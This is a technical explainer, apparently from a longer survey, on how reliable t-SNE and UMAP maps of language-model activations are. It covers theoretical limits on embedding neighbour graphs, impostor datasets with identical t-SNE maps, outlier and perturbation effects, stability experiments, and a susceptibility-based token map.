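With α = 1, a reader could recover the whole graph by joining every pair of dots closer than r. With α = 0.5, some non-neighbours may be closer together than some neighbours, but never closer than half of r. The definition sets no other constraints, so clusters can be in any order and at any distance from each other.

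The simplest graph that cannot fit in the plane is a star, in which one hub is linked to many leaves and the leaves are not linked to each other. All the leaves must lie within r of the hub. At α = 1 they must also be more than r apart, so any two are more than 60° apart as seen from the hub, and only five fit. At α = 0.5, about 19 fit.

Snoeck and colleagues extend this packing argument to any graph and any kind of space. They measure how much room a space has by its doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls can cover any ball of twice their radius. In the plane, four discs cannot cover a disc of twice their radius but eight can, so the plane has doubling dimension 3.

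Suppose no two points in the graph are more than Δ links apart. Each link is shorter than r on the page, so the whole drawing is less than rΔ across. Now cover the drawing with balls of radius αr/2. Two dots in the same ball are less than αr apart, so they must be neighbours. Each ball therefore holds a clique, meaning a group of points that are all neighbours of one another. If it takes at least P cliques to make up the graph, it takes at least P balls to cover the drawing. A space of doubling dimension d never needs more than (4Δ/α)^d of them, so

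d ≥ log P / log(4Δ/α)

A star with n points has P = n − 1 and Δ = 2, so the dimension it needs grows like log n. A long chain also consists of many cliques, but its Δ is large too, and it is easy to draw.

The formula holds for every notion of distance, so it is loose for any particular one. For d = 3 and α = 1, it allows a star with 512 leaves, although at most five fit in the plane.

### How many points are too many

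To see what is typical, we can toss a coin for each pair of points to decide whether they are neighbours. Any two points then almost certainly have a neighbour in common, so Δ is 2, and no clique has more than about 2√n points. For n above 82, Snoeck and colleagues prove that all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of graphs need

d ≥ (log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

At α = 1 this exceeds 3 only when n is above 4 · 8⁶ = 1,048,576.

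In such a graph each point has about n/2 neighbours, far more than in the graphs that t-SNE and UMAP use. Snoeck and colleagues also treat random graphs in which every point has exactly k neighbours, and there the required dimension grows like log n / log log n. Their theorem requires an even k, and 16 is close to UMAP's default of 15. With k = 16, α = 1 and a million points, the bound is about 2.5, and it passes 3 only at about 19 million points.

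These figures apply to the roomiest space of doubling dimension 3, whereas a page is a Euclidean plane, so they don't show that ordinary maps are safe. For Euclidean space, Snoeck and colleagues prove that nearly all graphs on n points need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions at α = 1. A typical dense graph with about 50 or more points therefore doesn't fit on a page.

For the sparse graphs, we can count how many dots would fit in the drawing. In nearly every random graph with a million points and k = 16, a path of at most 21 links joins any two points. Neighbours are drawn at most r apart, so the whole drawing would fit in a square with sides of 21r. That square divides into 900 small squares with sides of 0.7r. Dots in the same small square are less than r apart, so they must all be neighbours, and with k = 16 there can be at most 17 of them. The drawing therefore has room for at most 15,300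 of the million dots. Allowing non-neighbours to be as close as half of r raises the limit only to about 61,000.

| Typical graph, α = 1 | Too large for doubling dimension 3 | Too large for the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all pairs are neighbours | above 1,048,576 points | from about 50 points |
| 16 neighbours per point | above about 19 million | from about 7,000 |

Clusters help less than one might hope. Snoeck and colleagues divide the points into k groups and link each pair with probability p inside a group and a lower probability q across groups. If p = 1, every group is a clique, and for α up to 1 the required dimension depends only on the number of groups, since a map can put each group on a single spot. Otherwise it grows with n. For groups of equal size,

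d ≥ [(1 − ξ) log n + ξ log(k/2)] / log(8/α), with ξ = p + q − pq

The published theorem has p − q + pq, but the proof uses the version given here. With ten groups, a million points, p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and α = 1, the bound is only 1.3, so its growth matters more than its size. The model also represents separate groups oddly, because it links each point to a tenth of the points outside its group.

### Whether activations have graphs like these

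Random graphs are a poor model of activations. If activation A is close to B and B is close to C, then A is usually fairly close to C, so two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours themselves, whereas in a sparse random graph they almost never are. Snoeck and colleagues leave open the question of data on curved surfaces.

But counting squares also works for data with a regular geometry. Suppose about a million points form a grid in some number of dimensions, and each point's neighbours are the ones directly next to it. No clique has more than two points, so at α = 1 each small square on the page can hold at most two dots.

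| Dimension of the grid | Points per side | Links across | Most dots the page could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 16 million |
| 3 | 100 | 297 | 361,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 54 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 3,700 |

Only the two-dimensional grid fits. A d-dimensional grid has roughly m^d points within m links of a given point, while the available area on the page grows only as m². Exact preservation therefore fails when the sample is large and the activations vary in more than two directions, even if they do not resemble a random graph.

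Activations seem to vary in more than two directions, and the number of directions seems to depend on the layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension from the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. This ratio is typically 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. In all six models it examined, the estimated dimension rose from the first layer to a peak in the middle layers. If these estimates are right, the middle layers are the hardest to draw in two dimensions. But the estimator returns a number for any data, so its results are weak evidence that activations lie on a smooth surface.

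Activations also contain something close to stars. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, call a point a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points. They generally found hubs when they compared internal vectors by distance in five language models with about seven or eight billion parameters.

One such hub rules out a perfect drawing at α = 1 if two points count as neighbours whenever either has the other on its list. Each of the 100 points has the hub on its list and room for only nine others, so there are at most 900 links among the 100. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that the 100 include at least six points, no two of which are neighbours. Those six form a star with the hub at its centre, but a star drawn in the plane at α = 1 can have at most five leaves.

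This standard is strict, because a single misplaced pair among a million points counts as failure. Snoeck and colleagues leave as an open problem what share of the neighbourhoods a good map could get right. The best evidence still comes from measuring maps, such as a t-SNE map of MNIST that preserved 34% of neighbours.

Li and Mossel prove a result about nearly all points rather than at least one, but it concerns how close points are, not which points are neighbours. Suppose a million points lie at random on a sphere in thousands of dimensions, so that nearly all pairs are about 1.4 apart, and a map places them on a page divided into 10,000 squares. However the map works, at most 10,000 dots can have a square to themselves, so at least 99% share a square with a dot whose original point is far away. Touching dots therefore need not represent similar vectors, though the map may still have the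 neighbours in the right order, since even each point's nearest neighbour is far away.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE maps have a more specific blind spot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that if we add the same constant to every squared distance in the data, the t-SNE map stays the same. (They credit John Lee and Michel Verleysen, who studied the property in 2011.)

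This follows directly from the formula for the affinities. Write D_ij for the squared distance between x_i and x_j. After we add C to every squared distance, the affinity is

exp(−(D_ij + C) / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−(D_ik + C) / 2σ_i²)

The factor exp(−C/2σ_i²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Each bandwidth therefore gives the same affinities and the same perplexity as before, and searching for the bandwidth that gives the chosen perplexity returns the same value.

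For example, suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 2, and σ² = 0.5. The weights are e⁻¹ and e⁻², and the affinities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the squared distances are 101 and 102, the weights are e⁻¹⁰¹ and e⁻¹⁰², and the affinities are again 0.73 and 0.27, even though the second neighbour is now only 0.5% further away than the first, compared with 41% before.

For any dataset, there is another in which the squared distance between every two points is larger by 100. We can construct it by moving each point √50 units along a new axis of its own. Any two points then differ by √50 on two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

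Random noise in many dimensions does almost the same thing. Independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. As Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, t-SNE's insensitivity to such a change also helps it find structure under high-dimensional noise.

### Strong and weak clusters with the same picture

Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all points. It is 1 for perfect clusters and about 0 if there is no separation.

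Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 2 between points in different clusters. With two clusters, the silhouette score is 1 − 1/√2 = 0.29. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 1 − √(101/102) = 0.005 but leaves the t-SNE map unchanged.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with clusters and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is an impostor dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's. The two datasets have exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, including all the local minima. Even a map that shows two perfect clusters, each at a single point, could come from data with a silhouette score as close to zero as we like.

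An impostor dataset was made from a well-known dataset of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell, by shrinking all the squared distances between cells, adding 1 to each, and computing points with the resulting distances. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets are hard to tell apart, but tables of the distances between all pairs of cells show clear blocks for the real data and much fainter ones for the impostor.

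An exact impostor of n points can need up to n − 1 dimensions, which is 999,999 for a million tokens. An activation has a few thousand entries, so large samples of activations can only come close to this extreme. Many people also reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. Even after PCA, Bergam and colleagues obtained similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores in a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions.

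### Different pictures from nearly equal data

The same trick also shows that nearly identical datasets can have very different t-SNE maps. If we shrink any two datasets with the same number of points until all their squared distances are below 0.01, then add 1 to each squared distance, they all lie between 1 and 1.01, so the two datasets agree to within 1%. But each keeps the t-SNE map of its original dataset, and the originals can be as different as we like. Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this with 200 nearly equidistant points, for which changes of at most 1% produce strikingly different maps.

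This is weaker evidence against stability than it seems. When all distances lie within 1% of each other, a 1% change is as large as all the structure in the data, so the map should change. The same change would matter much less if the distances varied by a factor of two. The changes were also designed to have this effect, and random ones may do less, so experiments are needed to measure how much ordinary maps vary from run to run.

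The theorem matters most when the distances between activations are nearly equal. Many high-dimensional datasets have this property, but Nielsen and colleagues were surprised to find that comparisons between language-model vectors did not always show it.

### One added point

Bergam and colleagues also changed a map by adding a single point. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed. The result was similar with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

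In so many dimensions, the points are nearly equidistant. If every squared distance between them is 1, the squared distance from each point to the mean is just under 0.5, so a point added at the mean is the nearest neighbour of every other point. In data with few dimensions, a point at the mean is close only to the points around it.

The perplexity setting makes this worse. To give a point only 30 effective neighbours when hundreds are almost equally distant, the search has to choose a narrow bandwidth, which favours the added point because it is the only one that is closer. If the other points are exactly equidistant and the perplexity is 30, the entropy formula gives the added point's share of each other point's affinity.

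| Points in the data | Affinity that goes to the added point |
|---|---|
| 400 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 79% |

A larger sample therefore gives no protection at a fixed perplexity. At a perplexity of 1, all the affinity goes to the added point. Bergam and colleagues prove that in this case two datasets with silhouette scores of 0 and 0.42 can have identical maps once the point is added.

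The map of real text was less fragile, and damaging it took far more than one point. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from a language model. They added 220 points designed to damage the map, each placed between the centre of a cluster and the average of ten random articles. This roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics on the map. The hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found suggest that such points can also occur naturally, but neither group tested whether natural hubs merge clusters on a map.

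### Outliers that look ordinary

No t-SNE map can show an extreme outlier. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points, divided by the width of those other points, or by 1 if that width is less than 1. This ratio can be any size in the data, but on a t-SNE map where gradient descent has converged, it cannot exceed about 3.27 for any large sample.

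The distance of an outlier from the other points in the map is limited because, after symmetrising, its affinities with them make up at least 1/(2n) of the total, however far away it is in the original data. In the map, its share falls with the square of its distance from the other points. If that distance is ten times the width of the area they occupy, its share is about 1/(100n). The attraction is then about 50 times the repulsion, so the outlier moves inwards.

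In practice the ratio was rarely above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Adding about 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles did not damage the topic clusters on the t-SNE map. This helps a reader who wants to see the topics, but on such a map an activation unlike any other in the sample would look like an ordinary member of some group.

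### The same tests on UMAP

UMAP is not exactly invariant to adding a constant to every squared distance, because it uses distances instead of squared distances and subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. For example, if three neighbours are at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, the second is 41% as far away as the third after the subtraction. Adding 100 to each squared distance lowers this to 33%. UMAP then rescales the distances, so the weights change only modestly. The links stay the same because the neighbours stay in the same order.

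The experiments by Bergam and colleagues are consistent with this. Their UMAP maps of the blood cells and their impostor had qualitatively the same clusters in different positions. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points.

A single added point distorted the UMAP map less than the t-SNE map, though several added points could greatly change the shapes of UMAP's clusters. The weights probably explain part of this. At the default setting, UMAP gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1 out of a total of 3.9, so an added point that is the nearest neighbour of every other point gets about a quarter of each point's weight, however large the sample is. UMAP did worse with outliers, which it tended to place deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

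### What a visible cluster is still evidence for

The impostors keep the order of the neighbours. If B is closer to A than C is in the original data, the same is true in the impostor, so any method that uses only this order finds the same groups in both. The groups on the map are real in that sense, and t-SNE has exaggerated them, not invented them. (It can also show false groups, as earlier examples did, but additive invariance is not the reason.)

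Well-separated groups can also have a low silhouette score. For example, two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions might have variance 1 in every direction and centres ten units apart. Squared distances between points are about 4,000 within a cloud and 4,100 between clouds, so the silhouette score is only 0.012. Yet a cut halfway between the centres puts only about one point in 3.5 million on the wrong side. A t-SNE map that showed two separate clusters would be more informative than the score.

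A gap on a map is some evidence of a group in the neighbour order, but it is no evidence of how different that group is from the rest. Measuring that difference requires the original vectors.

There are also theorems in t-SNE's favour. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, prove that sufficiently separate clusters do appear. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside the cluster. Their theorem has two main conditions, in terms of a typical squared distance b for each cluster and a constant γ:

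- Within a cluster, no squared distance is below b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger b.

With suitable settings, every cluster is then fully visible with probability at least 99%. The proof builds on work by George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger, who showed that the dots in each cluster move closer together. Arora and colleagues add that the centres of the clusters stay apart.

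The theorem applies to round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions if their centres are at least about d^(1/4) apart, up to logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 8, while each cloud has a radius of 64. The centres can therefore be much closer together than the radius of a cloud, which is where additive invariance helps.

The settings in the theorem are far from normal practice. For k clusters and n points, the exaggeration factor has to be well above k²√n log n and well below n. With two clusters and a million points, the limits are about 55,000 and a million, whereas programs use 12. With ten clusters, the lower limit rises to about 1.4 million, so no factor satisfies both limits. The required separation also increases with n. The theorem describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, before the much longer phase that produces the final picture.

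Li and Mossel examined whether the later phase could undo the separation. They used points on a high-dimensional sphere with a thin band around the equator removed, which leaves two groups. Their theorem predicts that the best map squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny area, while the result of Arora and colleagues suggests the two groups should be visible. Their experiments mostly supported a combination of these predictions, in which the groups are separate when one zooms in, but the arrangement inside each group is unreliable. The map right after early exaggeration also looked quite different from the final one.

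These guarantees apply only to data that meet their conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Zhirong Yang, Yuwei Chen and Jukka Corander, who collected real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show, even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions set by Arora and colleagues. A map without visible clusters is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain no groups.

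## Experiments with repeated and resampled maps

Bergam and colleagues changed the data in ways chosen to alter t-SNE maps, so their results don't show how much maps ordinarily vary. Other groups have measured ordinary variation by running UMAP or t-SNE repeatedly, on the same data or on slightly altered copies. Some maps barely change between runs, while others change so much that the number of visible clusters differs. Very few of these experiments change the sample size by a large factor, so they provide little evidence about whether maps approach a limit as the sample grows.

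### The first subsampling test

In the paper that introduced UMAP, McInnes and colleagues tested subsample stability on a million immune cells, with 17 measurements per cell. They mapped a random sample of the cells, found the same cells on a map of the full dataset, and calculated the average Procrustes distance per cell between the two sets of positions. With 5% of the cells, or 50,000, UMAP's distance was already smaller than t-SNE's at any sample size, including the full million.

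The 5% subsample is a fairly demanding test of the coarse layout, because a cell's 15 nearest neighbours in the subsample come from roughly its 300 nearest in the full data. The two maps still line up. But Procrustes distance mostly reflects the coarse layout, so the result gives little information about which cells are next to each other.

It is also weak evidence of a limit, because the bandwidth shrinks slowly as cells are added. With the number of neighbours held constant, going from 50,000 to a million cells reduces the bandwidth to 0.55 of its starting value if the cells vary in five directions, and only to 0.84 if they vary in all 17.

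The comparison with t-SNE is harder to interpret. McInnes and colleagues raised the number of t-SNE steps from 1,000 to 1,500 for this dataset, which significantly improved t-SNE's Procrustes distances, so some of the remaining error may come from runs that stopped too early. The two methods also usually started from different kinds of layout.

### The effect of the starting layout

Dmitry Kobak and George Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, re-examined a comparison on single-cell data in which UMAP had preserved large-scale structure better than t-SNE. UMAP starts from a spectral layout by default, whereas t-SNE programs at the time usually started from random positions. Both methods did about equally badly from random positions and about equally well from an informative layout, which suggests that much of UMAP's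 apparent advantage had come from its starting positions.

The same explanation may apply to the subsampling test. Spectral layouts converge as the sample grows, so a large subsample and the full dataset give UMAP similar starting positions. If neither run moves the clusters far, the finished maps will be similar whatever the objective.

A fixed informative start can also make maps look the same in ways that the data don't determine. Suppose the data contain four clusters, all equally far apart, and each map puts them at the corners of a square. Because the distances are equal, the cluster diagonally opposite A could just as well be B, C or D. With random starts, two runs would produce the same arrangement about a third of the time, so a reader who compared a few runs would see that the arrangement is arbitrary. With a PCA start calculated from the same sample, every run would probably produce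 the same arrangement, and a reader could wrongly conclude that A is less similar to the cluster opposite it than to the other two.

A fresh sample would expose this mistake, because the data vary equally in all three directions that separate the clusters, and random variation in the sample determines which two the PCA initialization shows.

Random starts also bias the test, because they often lead to poor local minima, as in the one-dimensional runs by Calder and colleagues. Two runs from random starts can therefore disagree even when the data determine the arrangement.

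### One setting, with the start held fixed

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, measured how much a single setting matters when the start stays the same. They used a version of t-SNE that takes a network of weighted links instead of vectors. Its setting λ changes how each node's weight is shared among its neighbours. The program raises each weight p to a power γ, which it chooses separately for each node so that

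Σ p^γ = λ

and then divides by λ so that the new weights add up to one. At λ = 1 nothing changes. Larger values make the weights more equal, until they are all the same when λ equals the number of neighbours. Beyond that point the order reverses. For example, if a node has three neighbours with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting λ to 10.3 turns them into 0.19, 0.32 and 0.48.

For each of six networks, Wang and colleagues made maps at 16 values of λ between 0.1 and 150, using the same seed and starting layout throughout. They then averaged the Procrustes distance over all pairs of maps, in units of the typical distance of a dot from the centre. (Their version does not rescale the maps, so it counts growth as movement.) Four of the results were:

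| Network | Nodes | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST images, linked to near neighbours | 70,000 | 0.095 |
| PubMed citations | 19,717 | 0.193 |
| Citeseer citations | 3,327 | 0.760 |
| Cora citations | 2,708 | 0.854 |

With random starts, the maps varied by roughly 17–27% from seed to seed. Varying λ across its whole range changed the MNIST map less than this, so an experiment that changed both λ and the start could not have isolated the effect of λ on that map. On Cora, λ mattered far more than the start.

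This test measures sensitivity to a setting, and a map can fail it while passing every test of stability under new seeds or new data. It is still relevant to growing samples, because adding points while keeping the perplexity at 30 makes the neighbourhoods smaller. A map that changes a lot with the weighting of its neighbours may therefore also change a lot with the sample size.

### A thousand runs on the same data

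*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* contains the largest test of seed stability and comes with a public collection of more than a million maps. The experiment ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, with 1,000 runs for each dataset of fewer than 100,000 points, 100 runs for each of those with up to two million, and 10 runs for each larger one. It measured the Procrustes distance between each run's map and the map from the first run on the same dataset.

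Both the average distance and its spread differed greatly between datasets. On an artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and the outliers changed from run to run, so two people using identical settings could report different numbers of clusters. However, the distance measure would make a dataset look less stable than it is if the first run were unusual.

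The Gaussian cloud was at the other extreme. Its maps all showed the same spurious dense and sparse areas, and the median of 1,000 aligned runs was almost identical to a single run. Every run uses the same points, and therefore nearly the same neighbour graph and spectral start. The seed changes little except for small shifts in the starting positions and the choice of points to push away. Averaging more runs cannot remove chance clumps in the sample, because every run includes them, but a fresh sample would have clumps in different places.

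McInnes and colleagues warned about this effect in the UMAP paper, comparing it to the constellations that people see among the stars. They expected the false structure to fade as the sample grows. That is doubtful if n_neighbors stays at 15, because the local spacing of the points stays just as irregular. Instead, the false clumps probably become smaller and more numerous.

To reduce the false structure, the ensemble experiment changed the data slightly before each run and took the median of the maps. Adding 1% or 5% random noise reduced the false structure with little effect on the average quality scores. Stronger noise and subsampling worsened the scores for local structure but generally improved several scores for clusters and global structure.

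The effect of a given level of noise depends on the sample size. In a round three-dimensional Gaussian cloud of 1,000 points, the 15 nearest neighbours of a central point lie within about 0.38 standard deviations of it. Noise of 5% of a standard deviation in each direction moves a point by about 0.09, a quarter of that distance, so many chance clumps would survive. With 100,000 points, the neighbours lie within only 0.08, and the same noise scrambles them. Surviving 5% noise is therefore a much harder test for a pattern in the larger sample.

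Another approach is to remove the randomness from the algorithm. UMAP moves dots immediately after each random push, so the result depends on the order of the pushes. *ibUMAP* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random pushes with a calculated push from all the dots and moves every dot at once. In a benchmark of up to 71 datasets, its maps varied less from run to run. But in a controlled comparison on 59 datasets, where both methods used the same neighbour graph and starting layout, the share of neighbours its maps preserved was on average about two percentage points lower than UMAP's. Moving all the dots at once, without the other changes, lowered trustworthiness on all 59 datasets.

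### Which points move

An average over a whole map can hide a few points whose positions change from run to run. *GhostUMAP*, a method from 2024, looks for such points in a single run by adding copies of each point, called ghosts. The original points pull and push the ghosts but are not affected by them. Each ghost gets its own random pushes, so the distance between a point's ghosts shows how much chance affects its position.

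*GhostUMAP2* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2025) also varies the ghosts' starting positions. On a map scaled to a unit square, a point's ghosts start at random places within a distance r of it. The point is (r, d)-stable if they all finish within a distance d of it. A handwritten digit that looks partly like a 0 and partly like a 2 might be unstable, with some of its ghosts joining the cluster of 0s and others the cluster of 2s.

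Jung and colleagues used 16 ghosts per point on eight datasets of images, text and cells, with 5,620 to 400,000 points each. With r and d both set to 0.1, usually fewer than 1% of the points were unstable. Among the unstable points, the ghosts' starting and final distances were only weakly correlated, at about 0.15 at most. The full method made the layout stage about 12 times slower. A shortcut that drops the ghosts of settled points early reduced the slowdown to about five times and still found 89% of the unstable points on average.

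The 1% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the threshold is generous. If 70,000 points are spread evenly over the unit square, a circle of radius 0.1 contains about 2,200 of them. All 15 of a point's nearest neighbours could therefore change and the point would still count as stable.

The method also tests one point at a time while the others move as usual. By default, the ghosts appear after a fifth of the run, when much of the coarse arrangement is already in place. Even if two clusters would swap places under another seed, the ghosts could stay near their points and the map would appear stable. The method is better suited to finding points between groups than to testing how the groups are arranged.

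### Small changes to the data

Hasan and colleagues, who showed how fragile a PCA map can be by duplicating worm cells, also compared t-SNE and UMAP. They took five datasets with 1,440 to 6,188 points and changed them by resampling, duplicating outliers, or adding noise. For each kind and strength of change, they made ten altered datasets and ran each method on every one with five random seeds.

t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, but good scores on the original data did not guarantee stability:

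- On a collection of newsgroup posts, t-SNE's scores fell more sharply than UMAP's as the samples became smaller.
- On the worm cells, a noise strength of 0.02 was enough to make the branches of the t-SNE map less distinct, and some structures collapsed towards the centre.
- On 2,700 human blood cells, adding 2% of duplicated outliers spread one class of cells out and mixed it further into another class.

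UMAP was the more fragile method on an artificial dataset, a flat sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll and placed in 50 dimensions. The sheet is continuous, but noise of the same strength broke a narrow bridge between two parts of the UMAP map, so a reader of the noisy map might report two groups.

In the resampling part of the experiment, Hasan and colleagues drew points with replacement, so the same point could appear several times. In a resample as large as the original dataset, about 63% of the entries have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the sample. Fresh activations would rarely contain so many exact copies, so this is not quite a test with fresh samples. t-SNE and UMAP both build the map from nearest neighbours, and no neighbour can be nearer than an exact copy, so some of the measured change may come from the copies. Drawing a smaller sample without replacement avoids them but also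 changes the sample size.

### Networks that place new points

Adding points to a standard t-SNE map requires making a new map. A parametric projection avoids this by training a neural network to reproduce an existing map. The trained network is an explicit function T from vectors to map positions, so it can place a new vector without moving the existing points.

Dennig and Keim (2026), in *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections*, tested whether such networks put nearly identical inputs in nearly the same place. They trained networks on t-SNE and UMAP maps of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. For each class they picked one typical image as an anchor, made 2,000 copies with noise mild enough to keep the image recognisable, and had the network place the copies. A copy counted as an error if it landed closer to another class's anchor than to its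 own.

The results for the UMAP map of MNIST, averaged over ten runs, show that ordinary quality scores can miss this kind of instability.

| Network | Copies nearer to a wrong anchor | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.4% | 0.859 |
| Small, with slope penalty | 0.6% | 0.858 |
| Large | 6.9% | 0.867 |
| Large, with slope penalty | 0.3% | 0.865 |

The small network misplaced almost a third of the copies, yet its trustworthiness was practically the same as in the version that misplaced 0.6%. The copies moved 1.80 units on average and their centre moved 1.76, so nearly all of the movement was in a common direction, rather than scattered around their anchors. The way Dennig and Keim made the copies may have contributed to this. They cut off pixel values below zero, so noise could only brighten the black background of a digit, and all the copies became brighter in the same way.

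The slope penalty adds the average squared slope of T to the training loss, much like the attraction in Murray and Pickarski's modified objective. Such a penalty can smooth over real gaps, but it did little harm in this experiment. On the UMAP map of MNIST, it improved the networks' accuracy on images outside the training set. On the t-SNE map, it lowered the large network's trustworthiness from 0.872 to 0.863.

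This is the stability of a finished map under perturbation. The network takes its layout from one t-SNE or UMAP map, including any false clusters, and places all new points in that layout. The picture will look stable even after someone adds a million new activations, but only because the layout has not been recalculated.

### Few experiments vary the sample size

Most of these experiments keep the number of points constant or nearly constant. For each experiment, the table lists the ratio of the largest to the smallest sample of the same data.

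| Experiment | What changed | Ratio of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Start and random pushes for single points | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | One setting | 1 |
| Dennig and Keim | Noise on new points | 1 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Resampling, outliers, noise | 1.2 |
| McInnes and colleagues | Subsampling | at least 20 |
| *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* | Seed, noise, subsampling | 100 |

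The last row is less useful than its ratio suggests because the experiment did not report whether maps of 1% of the data looked like maps of all of it. Instead, it combined the maps at each subsample level, from 99.9% of the data down to 1%, and ranked the results by quality. The 2018 test is therefore the only one in the table that compares positions across more than a tenfold difference in sample size, and it used a single dataset.

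A more systematic experiment used a different method, Mapper, which summarises data as a network. Mapper divides the points into overlapping bins, clusters the points in each bin, and links clusters that share points. *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) reports tests that started with 200 points and doubled the sample until it reached 51,200. Instability fell as the sample grew. In another test, which kept the number of points constant, instability rose with the number of bins.

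The two results have opposite implications for a method that looks at finer detail as it gets more data, such as t-SNE at a constant perplexity. More points in the same neighbourhood would make the map more stable, but at a constant perplexity the number of points per neighbourhood does not increase. The improvement seen with Mapper therefore may not carry over to t-SNE.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) comes closest to such an experiment on neural activations. It compares UMAP fits on 100,000 and 500,000 activations and finds extreme outliers far more often with 500,000. A fivefold increase in sample size is too small to test whether the maps approach a limit. If the activations vary in ten directions, for example, the increase reduces the bandwidth by only 15%.

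## Maps of tokens inside language models

A researcher with a map of one language model needs to work out which parts of it to believe. Two studies from 2025 published maps of tokens and described how they checked them. The main structures survived the checks in both studies, but neither study compared its map with one made from other texts.

### A map of susceptibilities

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps 260,000 tokens from a small language model with 3 million parameters. It represents each token by a vector of 16 susceptibilities, rather than by activations. Each susceptibility corresponds to one of the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Susceptibility is a measure from statistical physics that *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted to neural networks.

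To estimate susceptibilities, a program makes many small random changes to the model's weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. For a token y after a context x, the susceptibility of a head C is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C change, ℓ_xy is the loss on this one token, and L is the average loss. If χ is negative, changes to the head that harm the model as a whole do extra harm to this prediction, so the head probably helps the prediction; if χ is positive, the head probably hurts it. Two tokens are close together when the same heads help and hurt their predictions.

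Wang and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of 13 text collections, including computer code, legal opinions and mathematics problems. They rescaled each entry to a standard deviation of 1 and ran UMAP with n_neighbors set to 45. The map is three-dimensional, but the published pictures are flat views of it, so dots that overlap in a picture may be far apart in the map.

The dots form a long body with coloured stripes, which the paper calls a "rainbow serpent". The colours show simple categories of token, such as numbers and word endings. Word endings lie along one side of the body, and induction tokens lie along the other. Induction tokens complete a repeated sequence, like the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". A "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks sticks out of the body. Nobody had noticed such a structure in this model before.

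### Changing the settings

Wang and colleagues made maps with n_neighbors from 15 to "the equivalent of 8000" and dismissed anything they could not see in every map. To reach the highest value, they kept one token in eight and set n_neighbors to 1,000. Varying min_dist between 0 and 0.5 made no substantial difference.

The downsampling step assumes that a map depends on the ratio of n_neighbors to the sample size n. A theorem shows that t-SNE has a large-sample limit when the corresponding ratio is fixed, but no such theorem covers UMAP. The assumption is reasonable in one respect, because a token's 1,000 nearest neighbours in the smaller sample fill about the same region as its 8,000 nearest in the full one. But UMAP makes the weights of a point's links add up to log₂(n_neighbors), which does not grow in proportion to n_neighbors.

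| Points | n_neighbors | Share of the sample | Total weight per point | Average weight per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 15 | 0.006% | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 260,000 | 45 | 0.017% | 5.5 | 0.12 |
| 32,500 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 10.0 | 0.010 |
| 260,000 | 8,000 (not run) | 3.1% | 13.0 | 0.0016 |

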